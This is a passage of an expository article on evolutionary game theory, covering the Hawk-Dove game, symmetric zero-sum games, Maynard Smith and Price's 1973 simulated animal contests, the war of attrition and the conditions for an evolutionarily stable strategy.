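# The Replicator Dynamic and Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Symmetric Two-Player Games

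## Symmetric games and the populations that play them

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how the mix of behaviours in a population changes when the success of each behaviour depends on what other members do. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain how animals compete, and economists, sociologists and computer scientists have since adopted it. Its mathematics comes from classical game theory, which analyses the choices of rational players, but it does not assume that anyone reasons. An animal may inherit its behaviour, and behaviours that lead to more offspring become more common.

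Two ideas are central to much of the field. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy in "The Logic of Animal Conflict" (1973). It is a strategy that, once common, does better than any rare alternative. The replicator dynamic goes back to Taylor and Jonker's "Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics" (1978). It is an equation in which a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Both ideas use a few definitions from classical game theory and a second interpretation of them, in which a list of probabilities describes a population.

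### Payoffs, strategies and equilibrium

A two-player game consists of a set of options for each player, the *pure strategies*, and a number for each player, the *payoff*, for every combination of options. When the options are few, the payoffs fit into a table, the *payoff matrix*. In the Hawk-Dove game two animals compete for a resource. A Hawk fights until it wins or suffers injury, while a Dove retreats from a Hawk and shares with another Dove. Write V for the value of the resource and C for the cost of injury. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, a Hawk gets (V − C)/2 against a Hawk and V against a Dove, and a Dove gets 0 against a Hawk and V/2 against a Dove. With V = 2 and C = 4 the matrix is:

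| | against Hawk | against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 |

Each entry is the payoff to the player whose strategy labels the row. The −1 is an average, because a Hawk that fights a Hawk is equally likely to gain 2 or lose 4.

A player may also randomise, for instance by tossing a coin between Hawk and Dove. A *mixed strategy* is a list x = (x₁, …, xₙ) of probabilities, one for each pure strategy, that add up to 1. A pure strategy is the special case in which one probability is 1 and the rest are 0. If A is the payoff matrix and aᵢⱼ its entry in row i and column j, a player who uses x against an opponent who uses y has the expected payoff

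x·Ay = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ aᵢⱼ yⱼ.

The vector Ay lists what each pure strategy earns against y, and x·Ay is the average of these payoffs, weighted by the probabilities in x. If the opponent plays Hawk a quarter of the time, Hawk earns ¼(−1) + ¾(2) = 5/4 and Dove earns ¼(0) + ¾(1) = 3/4. A player who tosses a fair coin to choose between them earns the average of the two, which is 1.

The *support* of a mixed strategy is the set of pure strategies to which it gives positive probability. With two pure strategies, the possible mixtures form a line segment with a pure strategy at each end. With three, they form a triangle with a pure strategy at each corner. Each edge contains the mixtures that leave out one of the three. The *interior* is everything off the edges, where every pure strategy has positive probability.

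A strategy x is a *best reply* to y if no other strategy earns more against y, so z·Ay ≤ x·Ay for every z. A pair of strategies, one for each player, is a *profile*. A profile is a *Nash equilibrium* if each strategy is a best reply to the other, so neither player can gain by changing alone. The equilibrium is *strict* if changing alone always lowers a player's payoff. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may mix. It also showed that a mixture is a best reply only if every pure strategy in its support is one, since the mixture's payoff is an average of theirs. This gives a convenient test for equilibrium.

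A strict equilibrium is therefore always pure, because if a player's best reply mixes Hawk and Dove, either Hawk or Dove alone would do equally well. John Harsanyi made the same observation in the Nobel seminar recorded in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (1994), by Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues. At a mixed equilibrium each player has infinitely many other best replies, which makes the equilibrium potentially unstable. Much of evolutionary game theory is about when such equilibria are actually unstable.

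Hawk-Dove has both strict and non-strict equilibria. Hawk and Dove each earn ½ against an opponent who chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, so two players who both choose this way are in equilibrium, but not a strict one. The profile in which one player plays Hawk and the other plays Dove is a strict equilibrium, because switching would reduce the Hawk player's payoff from 2 to 1 and the Dove player's from 0 to −1.

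### Symmetric games and symmetric profiles

In general a two-player game needs two matrices, A for the row player's payoffs and B for the column player's, where bᵢⱼ is what the column player gets when the row player uses i and the column player uses j. A game is *symmetric* if both players have the same pure strategies and bᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ for every i and j. In matrix terms B is the *transpose* of A, written Aᵀ, which is A with its rows and columns exchanged. A payoff then depends on which strategies meet and not on who uses which, so the single matrix A describes the whole game. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, contrast this with an encounter between a buyer and a seller, where the two sides have different roles. (Some authors list the column player's payoffs with that player's own strategy first. The condition then reads A = B, and it picks out the same games.)

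A *symmetric profile* is a pair (x, x) in which both players use the same strategy, pure or mixed. The set of all such pairs is the *diagonal*. Nash's 1951 paper contains a second existence theorem, less famous than the first, which guarantees that every finite symmetric game has an equilibrium on the diagonal. Such an equilibrium is an x that is a best reply to itself:

z·Ax ≤ x·Ax for every z.

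Since x alone specifies the symmetric profile (x, x), Hofbauer and Sigmund, like most of the literature, call x itself a Nash equilibrium. In Hawk-Dove with these payoffs, the only such x plays Hawk and Dove with probability 1/2 each.

Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, argues that the symmetric equilibrium is the relevant one for natural selection when players are drawn from a population and matched at random. He grants that it seems more natural for one animal to escalate and the other to give way than for both to choose at random.

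### From one player's odds to a population's shares

Suppose each member of a very large population always uses one pure strategy, and let xᵢ be the share of members that use strategy i. The list x is now a *population state*. Like a mixed strategy, it consists of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. A population of half Hawks and half Doves has the state (½, ½), which is also the mixed strategy of a single player who chooses between Hawk and Dove by flipping a fair coin.

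If members meet in random pairs, their expected payoffs also match those of the two-player game. A member's opponent uses strategy j with probability xⱼ, so a member using strategy i has expected payoff (Ax)ᵢ, the i-th entry of Ax. A player in the two-player game has the same expected payoff from using i against an opponent who randomises according to x. The average payoff in the population is x·Ax. Sandholm notes that no member can gain by switching strategies exactly when x is a symmetric Nash equilibrium of the matrix game.

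Nash had seen this in his 1950 doctoral thesis, in a passage on what he called "mass action" that never appeared in his journal articles. Jörgen Weibull discussed the passage at the 1994 seminar. Nash imagined a population of participants for each position in the game. They learn from experience how well the pure strategies do, and need not know the game's structure or do any complex reasoning. He argued that if average behaviour settles down, the averages form an equilibrium. Biologists independently arrived at the picture of repeated random matching two decades later.

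In Nash's version, each position draws on its own population, whereas in the standard biological model of a symmetric game, both players come from the same one. In any state x, the row player and the column player each use strategy i with probability xᵢ. The population is therefore always at a symmetric profile, as Biggar and Shames (2023) point out in *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games*. Two animals that meet can still behave differently, and in a population of half Hawks and half Doves, half of all meetings are between a Hawk and a Dove. But no state of a single population corresponds to the profile "row player Hawk, column player Dove", because nothing marks an animal as a row player.

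The two readings of x differ in how selection acts on the population. A randomly matched player is as likely to face Hawk in a population where everyone tosses a coin to choose between Hawk and Dove as in one that is half Hawks and half Doves. Selection can change the mixed population of Hawks and Doves, because the two types may leave different numbers of offspring. It cannot change the population of coin-tossers until a mutant appears, because all its members are the same type. According to Sandholm, evolutionary stability in its original form concerns a population whose members all play the same mixed strategy, whereas the usual dynamic models concern populations whose members play different pure strategies.

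In both cases the population has to be large. *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli*, a 2025 paper that applies these tools, explicitly assumes that players are drawn at random each time from an infinite population. With only a few dozen animals, chance differences in who met whom could outweigh the averages.

In biology, a population can move towards higher payoffs without anyone trying to get them, because payoffs represent fitness. Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein, in their contribution to the 1994 seminar, describe strategies as behavioural programs inherited from one generation to the next, and fitness as, roughly, the expected number of surviving offspring. A strategy with a higher payoff therefore leaves more copies of itself. Taylor and Jonker build their model on this link between a strategy's success in the game and its frequency in later rounds.

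Payoffs are changes from a baseline, so a payoff of −1 means one fewer offspring than the animal would otherwise have. If an animal would raise five young without any contest, a Hawk that meets a Hawk can expect four, and a Hawk that meets a Dove can expect seven. The baseline is the same for everyone, so it doesn't affect which strategy does better.

### Rest points and stability

A *dynamic* is a rule that gives, for each population state, the direction and speed in which the state changes. A *rest point* is a state at which the rule produces no change. Real populations never sit exactly at a point, so what matters is the effect of a small disturbance, and here the vocabulary is exact. Hofbauer and Sigmund define three properties:

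- A rest point is *stable* if the state stays as close to it as one likes, for all later time, provided that it starts close enough.
- It is *attracting* if every state that starts near enough converges to it in the long run.
- It is *asymptotically stable* if it is both stable and attracting.

A marble at the bottom of a bowl, with some friction, is asymptotically stable because it rolls back after a small push. A marble on a level table is stable but not asymptotically stable, since after a small push it stops nearby and does not return. A marble on top of an upturned bowl is neither. Asymptotic stability requires staying nearby as well as converging, because a path that converges can still make a long detour first. Suppose a bead drifts clockwise round a ring and stops at only one spot. That spot is attracting but not stable, because a bead nudged just past it travels all the way round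 the ring before stopping there again.

In the Hawk-Dove game, let h be the share of Hawks in the population. A Hawk's expected payoff is −h + 2(1 − h) = 2 − 3h and a Dove's is 1 − h, so Hawks do better by 1 − 2h. If the type with the higher payoff increases its share, h rises when it is below ½ and falls when it is above ½, so h = ½ is asymptotically stable. The states h = 0 and h = 1 are also rest points, because a type with no members has no offspring. They are unstable, because a few Hawks among Doves increase their share, as do a few Doves among Hawks.

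The same definitions apply to sets of states as well as single points. A closed loop can be asymptotically stable as a whole, attracting nearby states, even though the population keeps circulating and never settles at one point on it.

### Rock-Paper-Scissors and symmetric zero-sum games

In Rock-Paper-Scissors each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the remaining one. With 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the matrix is:

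| | against Rock | against Paper | against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2011) trace the game to a 1928 paper by John von Neumann. Its only Nash equilibrium gives each strategy probability ⅓, and every strategy has an expected payoff of 0 against that mixture.

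Transposing this matrix swaps every 1 with a −1, and reversing all the signs then restores the original, so A = −Aᵀ. The Hawk-Dove matrix does not satisfy this condition because its upper left entry, −1, is unchanged by transposition and becomes 1 when the signs are reversed.

A game is *zero-sum* if one player's gain is always the other's loss, which means B = −A, and it is symmetric if B = Aᵀ. A *symmetric zero-sum game* meets both conditions, so A = −Aᵀ, which makes A skew-symmetric. Hawk-Dove is symmetric but not zero-sum, because two Hawks lose a total of 2 and two Doves gain a total of 2.

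Since aᵢᵢ = −aᵢᵢ, every entry on the main diagonal of the matrix is 0, so a strategy always ties with itself. Also, x·Ax = 0 for every x, because exchanging the two players both leaves x·Ax unchanged and reverses its sign. The average payoff in the population is therefore zero in every state, and no change in the mix of types can raise it. In Hawk-Dove, by contrast, the average runs from −1 when all are Hawks to 1 when all are Doves.

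A cycle of wins requires at least three strategies. With two, a skew-symmetric matrix has only one free number, so either one strategy beats the other or they tie. Duersch and colleagues note that a pure equilibrium always exists in this case. They also show that a larger symmetric zero-sum game lacks a pure equilibrium exactly when every pure strategy loses to some other, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors.

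"Symmetric" also has a broader meaning. In Matching Pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Shapley, in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, counts this game as symmetric because the players can trade places if one of them also swaps the labels Heads and Tails. But its payoff matrix A is not skew-symmetric, and he notes that most of the literature uses the narrower definition, A = −Aᵀ. A single-population model requires the narrower definition, because two animals drawn from the population to play Matching Pennies would have no way to settle which of them wins if the coins match.

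## Maynard Smith and Price's explanation of limited fighting

Maynard Smith and Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973) to explain why animals often limit their fighting. In many snake species, the males wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together furiously but do not attack when an opponent turns away and exposes its flank. The Arabian oryx has such long, backward-pointing horns that two males must kneel with their heads between their knees to fight. They found these cases puzzling because the winner of a fight between two males typically gains mates, territory or rank, and so passes on more genes than the loser. Natural selection might therefore be expected to produce deadly weapons and a readiness to use them.

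Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the scientific study of animal behaviour, had described similar restraint in cichlid fish. The London Review of Books recounts one example in its review of Maynard Smith's 1982 book on the subject. When one fish is ready to move on to mouth-fighting but its rival is still displaying side-on, it thrusts at its rival's exposed flank with open jaws but always stops short of the skin. Lorenz did not find this puzzling, because he believed that animals behave for the good of the species.

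### The dispute over group selection

The accepted explanation in 1973, much like Lorenz's, was that unrestrained fighting would injure so many animals that it would threaten the survival of the species. This relies on *group selection*, in which a trait spreads because groups that have it outlast groups that lack it. But within a herd, a deer that did strike exposed flanks would win more fights than its restrained neighbours and leave more offspring, and its descendants could take over the herd long before the herd died out.

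Maynard Smith and Price thought group selection could be effective, but only in rather special circumstances. Schwartz (2000), in *Death of an Altruist*, a biographical essay on Price, describes what seems to be such a case. Scientists in Australia had released a virus to control rabbits, and over time the virus became less deadly. Within a rabbit, the viruses that multiplied fastest had the advantage, but they soon killed the rabbit and died with it, because the mosquitoes that spread them do not bite dead rabbits. Herds of deer die out much less often than these groups of viruses. Price had published an equation in 1970 that can separate selection between groups from selection within them, so he had no objection to group selection in principle.

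The biologist William Hamilton had suggested in 1971 that contestants hold back because they may be relatives. Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, points out that this explanation works only if groups differ enough genetically, which they often do not. Maynard Smith and Price looked instead for a reason restraint would benefit the individual animal, even in a fight with an unrelated opponent.

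Maynard Smith and Price drew on game theory and on work by Hamilton and Robert MacArthur on the sex ratio, where the best choice also depends on what everyone else does. If most parents produce daughters, males are scarce and each one fathers more offspring on average, so a parent that produces sons will have more grandchildren. In 1967 Hamilton had looked for an "unbeatable strategy", which no individual could beat by doing something else once the whole population had adopted it.

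Richard Lewontin, a population geneticist, had applied game theory to evolution in 1961, but in his game a species plays against nature. He argued that the species should use the *maximin* strategy, the one with the best worst-case payoff. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, objects that this tacitly assumes group selection, and that the maximin strategy is not in general evolutionarily stable. In Hawk-Dove with V = 2 and C = 4, for example, the worst opponent is a Hawk, against which Dove earns 0 and any strategy that sometimes plays Hawk earns less than 0 on average. The maximin strategy is therefore always to play Dove, but a few Hawks would spread in a population of Doves. Sigmund (2005), in *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory*, says that Lewontin's approach left out competition within the population, where a strategy's success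 depends on how common it is.

### Price's unpublished manuscript

George Price was an American chemist who had worked at IBM and had no training in biology when he moved to London in 1967. According to Schwartz, he sent a paper called "Antlers, Intraspecific Combat, and Altruism" to *Nature* at the end of July 1968. The journal's referee read it, and the journal accepted it the following February on condition that he shorten it, but he never did. Frank could not find a copy in the 1990s, but *Birth of the first ESS* (2011) reports that the manuscript has since been found.

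Maynard Smith was the referee. In Web of Stories' *My first encounters with game theory, courtesy of George Price*, an interview recorded in 1997, he recalled a 50-page manuscript that correctly argued that animals avoid escalating fights because their opponents might retaliate. Price had made the argument in words, without a formal proof. Maynard Smith went to Chicago for three months to see whether he could prove it with game theory. There, as he recalled in Web of Stories' *Developing the Evolutionary Stable Strategy theory*, he worked out the conditions for evolutionary stability and invented the Hawk-Dove game. When he wanted to cite Price, he searched the indexes of *Nature* and found that the paper had never appeared. He tracked Price down in London, and they agreed to write a paper together.

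The 1973 paper took about three years. In Web of Stories' *Publishing a paper with George Price*, Maynard Smith called Price a perfectionist who wanted more mathematics, and said that he had to teach himself to program because some of the problem had no analytical solution. He also said that he had introduced game theory and defined the evolutionarily stable strategy himself. He had been more generous in 1972, when he said, as Frank quotes, that if there was anything in the idea, the credit should go to Price. Together, these accounts suggest that Price supplied the argument about retaliation and Maynard Smith the general concept. The paper calls the peaceful strategy "Mouse" because Price, who had become intensely religious, objected to the word "dove".

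### The simulated contests

In the model, two animals take turns. On each turn, an animal can use a conventional tactic (C), such as wrestling or a threat display; use a dangerous tactic (D), such as biting; or retreat (R). Each D has a 0.10 probability of seriously injuring the opponent. A seriously injured animal always retreats. When an animal retreats, the contest ends and the other animal wins. A D used as the first move or in response to a C is a *probe*, and a D used in response to a probe is *retaliation*.

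Maynard Smith and Price programmed five strategies:

- **Mouse** never uses D and retreats at once if its opponent does. Otherwise it plays C until the contest reaches a preset length.
- **Hawk** always uses D, and stops only when it suffers a serious injury or its opponent retreats.
- **Bully** opens with D and answers C with D. It answers D with C, and retreats if its opponent uses D a second time.
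- **Retaliator** opens with C and answers C with C until the preset length, but answers D with D.
- **Prober-Retaliator** is like Retaliator, except that it probes with probability 0.05 on the opening move or after a C. If the opponent retaliates, it goes back to C. If the opponent answers with C, it keeps using D.

Winning adds 60 to an animal's payoff and a serious injury subtracts 100. An animal loses 2 for each D by its opponent that causes only a scratch. An animal that avoids serious injury also receives up to 20 for the time and energy saved by a short contest, or nothing if the contest runs to its maximum length. Retreating uninjured carries no penalty, because the model represents a species in which a male has more than one chance to find a mate.

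The paper gives an example of a contest between two Prober-Retaliators, A and B. Both play C eleven times. A then probes, B retaliates, and they go back to C. A probes again on the twentieth move and B retreats. An uninjured Prober-Retaliator always retaliated in the simulation, so the second probe must have injured B. Under these rules, A gets 60 for winning, minus 2 for a scratch, plus a bonus for the time saved, and B gets −102.

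Five strategies make 15 pairings, counting each strategy against itself, and the computer ran 2,000 contests of each. These are the average payoffs to the strategy that labels the row:

| | against Hawk | against Retaliator | against Mouse | against Bully | against Prober-Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −19.5 | −18.1 | 80.0 | 74.6 | −18.9 |
| **Retaliator** | −22.3 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 57.1 | 23.1 |
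| **Mouse** | 19.5 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 19.5 | 17.2 |
| **Bully** | 4.9 | 11.9 | 80.0 | 41.5 | 11.2 |
| **Prober-Retaliator** | −20.1 | 26.9 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 21.9 |

Many of the entries are easy to check against the rules. A Hawk that meets a Mouse wins almost immediately and gets 60 + 20 = 80. When two Hawks meet, one gains 60 and the other loses 100, which averages −20 before small adjustments for scratches and saved time. Two Mice continue the contest to its maximum length and each wins about half the time, so they average close to 30.

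### Reading the table

Maynard Smith and Price worked out from the table which strategies selection would favor, without using the computer to simulate a population evolving over generations. If almost everyone uses one strategy, almost every opponent uses it too, so only that strategy's column matters.

In a population of Hawks, a Hawk earns −19.5. A rare Mouse earns 19.5 and a rare Bully 4.9, because both run away from Hawks. Both would therefore increase, so Hawk is not evolutionarily stable. A rare Retaliator would not increase. It earns −22.3, less than Hawk, because it gets into the same fights but never strikes first.

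In the Retaliator column, Retaliators earn 29.0 against each other, while a rare Hawk earns −18.1 because every one of its attacks starts a serious fight. Bully earns 11.9 and Prober-Retaliator 26.9. Mouse also earns 29.0, since neither Mouse nor Retaliator starts a fight and the two behave identically when they meet. Maynard Smith and Price call Retaliator evolutionarily stable because no strategy does better against it, although the tie with Mouse makes it a doubtful case under the formal definition later in their paper.

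Mouse and Bully both fail the test, since Hawk earns 80.0 in a population of Mice and 74.6 in a population of Bullies. Maynard Smith and Price call Prober-Retaliator "almost" stable. It earns 21.9 against itself, and only Retaliator does better against it, earning 23.1.

They expected a population to consist mainly of Retaliators or Prober-Retaliators, with mutation keeping the other types at low frequencies. Which of the two predominates depends on the share of Mice, because Mice are the only animals among these three types that give in to a probe. Suppose a share m of the population are Mice and the rest Retaliators. A Retaliator earns 29 whichever type it meets. A rare Prober-Retaliator earns

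56.7m + 26.9(1 − m) = 26.9 + 29.8m,

which exceeds 29 when m is greater than 2.1/29.8, or about 7%. As Prober-Retaliators become common, the share of Mice they need falls to about 4%, because probing costs a Retaliator's opponent slightly more than it costs a Prober-Retaliator's. So if Mice stay above 7%, Prober-Retaliators keep their advantage until they have replaced the Retaliators. Selection alone would not keep Mice that common among Prober-Retaliators, where a Mouse earns only 17.2. But Maynard Smith and Price note that young, old, sick and injured animals would behave like Mice whatever their genes.

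Maynard Smith and Price also use the Hawk column to speculate about rage. The best response to a Hawk is to retreat at once, so animals benefit from recognising reckless opponents, and therefore from looking reckless themselves. If every animal fakes fury, however, those that challenge the bluffers do well, and only a sign of madness that cannot be faked remains useful. They suggest that musth, a periodic state of frenzy in male elephants, may be an example, because a dark fluid runs down the animal's face and other elephants keep away.

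### How far the result extends

Maynard Smith and Price report that moderate changes to the numbers do not alter the general result, but that either of two large changes makes Hawk the favoured strategy. One is to raise the probability of injury from a single D from 0.10 to 0.90, so that the first blow usually decides the fight and the victim rarely gets the chance to retaliate. The other is to give an uninjured retreat a penalty of 100, the same as for a serious injury. This would describe an animal whose reproductive success depends entirely on a single fight. Raising the penalty for injury to 500 while leaving retreat unpenalised instead favours even more caution, as in a long-lived species with many opportunities to mate.

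The model predicts restraint only where opponents can hit back and where a loser that escapes unhurt may still reproduce later. *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, a review of the field's first decades, notes that animals do sometimes fight even when it does them serious harm, and treats this as a challenge to Price's claim that selection usually leads to peaceful settlements. Letters in the British Library show that Maynard Smith and Price had also worried about how realistic their models were.

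The model also leaves part of the original puzzle unexplained. *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games*, a 2024 paper, separates two observations within "limited war": animals often settle contests by ritual, and even their escalated fights may do little harm because their weapons are inefficient. The 1973 model addresses only the first, since it assumes dangerous weapons and explains why an animal would hold back from using them. This fits the snakes and the deer better than the oryx with its awkward horns. Price's "Antlers" manuscript paid particular attention to inefficient weapons. In a grant proposal that Frank quotes, Price observed that deer put a lot of resources into growing antlers, yet branching antlers are poor weapons against an opponent with a similar pair.

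### Contests of endurance

If two animals cannot injure each other, retaliation is no threat, and they may simply display until one gives up. Maynard Smith and Price asked how long each should persist, assuming no difference between them, such as prior ownership of a territory. This model is now called the *war of attrition*.

The winner gets a prize worth v. Displaying uses up both animals' time and energy at the same rate, so choosing how long to persist amounts to choosing m, the greatest cost an animal will accept. The contest ends when the less persistent animal gives up, and both animals have then incurred the lower of the two chosen costs. If the animals choose m₁ and m₂, with m₁ larger, the first gets v − m₂ and the second gets −m₂.

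No fixed m is evolutionarily stable. Suppose the prize is worth 6 and everyone persists up to a cost of 2. Each animal wins half its contests, so it earns 3 − 2 = 1 on average. A mutant that holds on a moment longer always wins and earns 4. Persistence would therefore tend to increase, but only up to a point. If everyone persists to a cost of 4, the average payoff is 3 − 4 = −1, and a mutant that gives up immediately does better with 0. In general, giving up immediately beats the common strategy once m is greater than v/2. (The 1973 paper mentions only the case where m is greater than v; Maynard Smith gave the lower threshold the following year.)

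There is, however, a stable mixture. Maynard Smith's 1974 paper gives the derivation. Let p(x) be the probability density with which opponents choose a maximum cost x. An animal that persists up to m then expects

E(m) = ∫₀ᵐ (v − x) p(x) dx − m ∫ₘ^∞ p(x) dx.

The first term comes from opponents that give up before m, and the second from those that last longer. At a mixed equilibrium every choice in use has to earn the same amount, so E(m) cannot depend on m. Setting its derivative to zero gives

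v p(m) = ∫ₘ^∞ p(x) dx.

The integral on the right is the probability that an opponent is still displaying when the cost reaches m. The equation thus says that an opponent which has lasted this long gives up at a rate of 1/v per unit of cost, no matter how long the contest has gone on. Holding on a little longer, at an extra cost d, gives a chance of about d/v of winning v. The expected gain is d, exactly what it costs. The only density with this constant rate is the exponential one,

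p(x) = (1/v) e^(−x/v).

With this density, about 63% of animals give up before the cost reaches v, and about 5% persist beyond 3v.

An equilibrium need not be stable, so Maynard Smith also compared the mixture with a mutant that always persists to a fixed m. Both earn the same against the mixture. Against the mutant, the mixture earns more than the mutant does by

2v e^(−m/v) − 3v/2 + m.

This has a minimum of about 0.19v, when m is about 0.69v, so the mixture always has the advantage over a mutant with a fixed persistence. A mutant that mixes in some other way requires a further argument.

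As elsewhere in evolutionary game theory, the mixture can take two forms. Each animal may always persist for a fixed time, with these times distributed exponentially across the population, or each may vary its persistence at random from contest to contest. In either case, a population whose members all persist for the same length of time is unstable.

An animal in this stable population gains nothing on average from its contests, because giving up immediately earns 0 and every other choice earns the same on average. Each animal wins half the time and spends v/2 on average, so the two together spend as much as the prize is worth. If v were the energy in a piece of food, the animals would use all the energy they ate in contests and starve. Maynard Smith replied that v measures the advantage of winning over losing, which here is the energy the loser needs to find similar food. The contests are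 still wasteful, because every animal would do better if all of them settled contests after a very short random time, but selection among individuals does not produce this behavior.

Selection also does not favour honesty about how long one intends to continue. If an animal revealed that it would give up before the cost reached v, its opponent could outlast it and win at a net gain. Maynard Smith therefore predicted that contests would vary greatly in length and that animals would display at constant intensity until they gave up. He found reasonable support for both predictions in M. J. A. Simpson's 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish. The contests varied greatly in length, and the eventual winners and losers showed no consistent differences in behaviour until near the end.

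*The Logic of Animal Conflict* contains no differential equations or zero-sum games, although later authors cite it in work on both. Its games are not zero-sum because in the table two Hawks both lose on average and two Mice both gain, and in the endurance contest delay lowers both animals' payoffs. Taylor and Jonker introduced the equations five years later. In *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies* (1981), Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues applied them to a simplified version of the five-strategy game. Later papers in that series also treated zero-sum games.

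## What makes a strategy evolutionarily stable

*The Logic of Animal Conflict* defines an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) twice. Near the beginning, Maynard Smith and Price define it roughly as a strategy such that, if most of the population adopted it, no mutant would have higher fitness. Retaliator meets this definition. The exact definition, given later in the part on contests of endurance, also covers ties in expected payoff.

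### The two conditions

Let p be a strategy, pure or mixed, in a symmetric game with payoff matrix A. It is an ESS if two conditions hold for every other strategy q:

- The *equilibrium condition*: q·Ap ≤ p·Ap. No strategy does better against p than p does.
- The *stability condition*: if q·Ap = p·Ap, then p·Aq > q·Aq. If q does as well against p as p does, then p must do better against q than q does.

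The equilibrium condition makes (p, p) a symmetric Nash equilibrium. The stability condition matters only when some strategy other than p is also a best reply to p, which is always the case when p is mixed.

Both conditions follow from the payoffs in a population with a few mutants, as Maynard Smith showed in 1974. Suppose a share 1 − ε of the population plays p and the remaining ε plays q. Everyone meets p with probability 1 − ε and q with probability ε, so a p-player's expected payoff exceeds a q-player's by

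(1 − ε)(p·Ap − q·Ap) + ε(p·Aq − q·Aq).

The first bracket, K, is p's lead over q against opponents who play p, and the second, L, is its lead against opponents who play q. When mutants are rare, nearly all opponents play p, so p is ahead if K is positive and behind if K is negative. If K is zero, p's lead depends only on the rare meetings with mutants, and p is ahead only if L is positive. So p earns more than every sufficiently rare mutant exactly when it meets the two conditions.

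A mutant that only ties with the resident strategy has no advantage, but Maynard Smith and Price still exclude it because its numbers can grow by *genetic drift*, the chance variation in how many offspring animals leave. Mutants would then meet each other often, and their payoffs against each other would begin to matter.

How rare the mutants have to be depends on K and L. As ε rises from 0 to 1, p's advantage changes linearly from K to L. If L is positive or zero, p does better than q at every share below 1. If L is negative, p does better only until ε reaches K/(K − L), which is the *invasion barrier* against q. In the 1973 table, Retaliators score 47.1 more than Hawks against a Retaliator (29.0 to −18.1) but 2.8 less against a Hawk (−22.3 to −19.5). The barrier is 47.1/49.9, so Hawks do better than Retaliators only when they make up more than 94% of the population.

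### Local superiority

An equivalent definition compares p with the population as a whole. A strategy p is *locally superior* if

p·Ax > x·Ax for every x close to p, other than p itself.

In words, wherever the population's average behaviour x is near p but not equal to it, a p-player earns more than the average. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund (1979), in *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, connect the two definitions with a line of algebra. In a population with a share ε of q-players, the average behaviour is x = (1 − ε)p + εq. Then p − x = ε(p − q), and therefore

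p·Ax − x·Ax = ε(p·Ax − q·Ax).

The left side is p's advantage over the population average, and the right side is ε times its advantage over the mutants, so p does better than the average exactly when it does better than the mutants.

A locally superior strategy is an ESS, since a small enough share of any mutant leaves x close to p. An ESS has a positive barrier against each mutant, so to prove the converse we need to show that the barriers against infinitely many mutants don't get arbitrarily close to zero. Consider the mutants that leave out at least one pure strategy in p's support. The barrier against them varies continuously (counting it as 1 where L is not negative), and these mutants form a closed and bounded set, so the barrier has a positive minimum on the set. Every x other than p lies on a straight line from p to one of these mutants. If x is close enough to p, the mutant's share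 in x is below that minimum, so p earns more than the average.

The argument also gives a single barrier that works against all mutants. In a handbook chapter also called *Evolutionary Game Theory*, Cressman and Apaloo (2016) say that local superiority is the more useful definition for extending the ESS to other kinds of games.

Local superiority also covers several mutants that arrive together, because their average behaviour counts as a single q. It guarantees only that p does better than the mutants do on average. For example, suppose slightly more Hawks than Doves enter a population that plays Hawk half the time, with V = 2 and C = 4. Hawk is then played more than half the time, so the Doves earn more than anyone else, including the original residents.

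### The ESS of the Hawk-Dove game

In the Hawk-Dove game, V is the value of the resource and C the cost of an injury. Against an opponent who plays Hawk with probability k, Hawk earns more than Dove by

k(V − C)/2 + (1 − k)V − (1 − k)V/2 = (V − kC)/2.

If V is less than C, the two earn the same when k = V/C. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, showed that playing Hawk with this probability is an ESS. Since all strategies tie against it, only the stability condition remains to be checked. Let p play Hawk with probability V/C and a mutant q with probability k. Their payoffs against q differ by the difference in how often they play Hawk, multiplied by Hawk's advantage over Dove:

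p·Aq − q·Aq = (V/C − k)(V − kC)/2 = (C/2)(V/C − k)².

This is positive for every k except V/C. A mutant that is too aggressive does worse because it meets other aggressive mutants, against which Dove would be the better choice, and one that is too timid misses chances to exploit other timid mutants.

At the evolutionarily stable mix of Hawks and Doves, a fraction (V/C)² of contests are between two Hawks and so risk injury. If the harm from an injury, C, is ten times the value of the resource, V, that fraction is 1%. The average payoff is (V/2)(1 − V/C), which is less than the V/2 that each animal would get if all played Dove. With V = 2 and C = 4, the average payoff is ½, half of what it would be if all played Dove.

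If V > C, Hawk gets a higher payoff than Dove against any opponent and is the only ESS. If V = C, the two strategies do equally well against Hawk, but Hawk does better against Dove, so Hawk is still an ESS, although not a strict equilibrium.

### Between strict and ordinary equilibrium

A *neutrally stable strategy* satisfies the stability condition with p·Aq ≥ q·Aq in place of the strict inequality. No rare mutant can do better than it, but some may do equally well. The table lists strict Nash equilibrium, evolutionary stability, neutral stability and Nash equilibrium in that order, and each implies the ones below it.

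| Concept | Condition on every q other than p | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Nash | q·Ap < p·Ap | driving on the left where everyone does |
| ESS | q·Ap ≤ p·Ap; if they are equal, p·Aq > q·Aq | Hawk with probability V/C |
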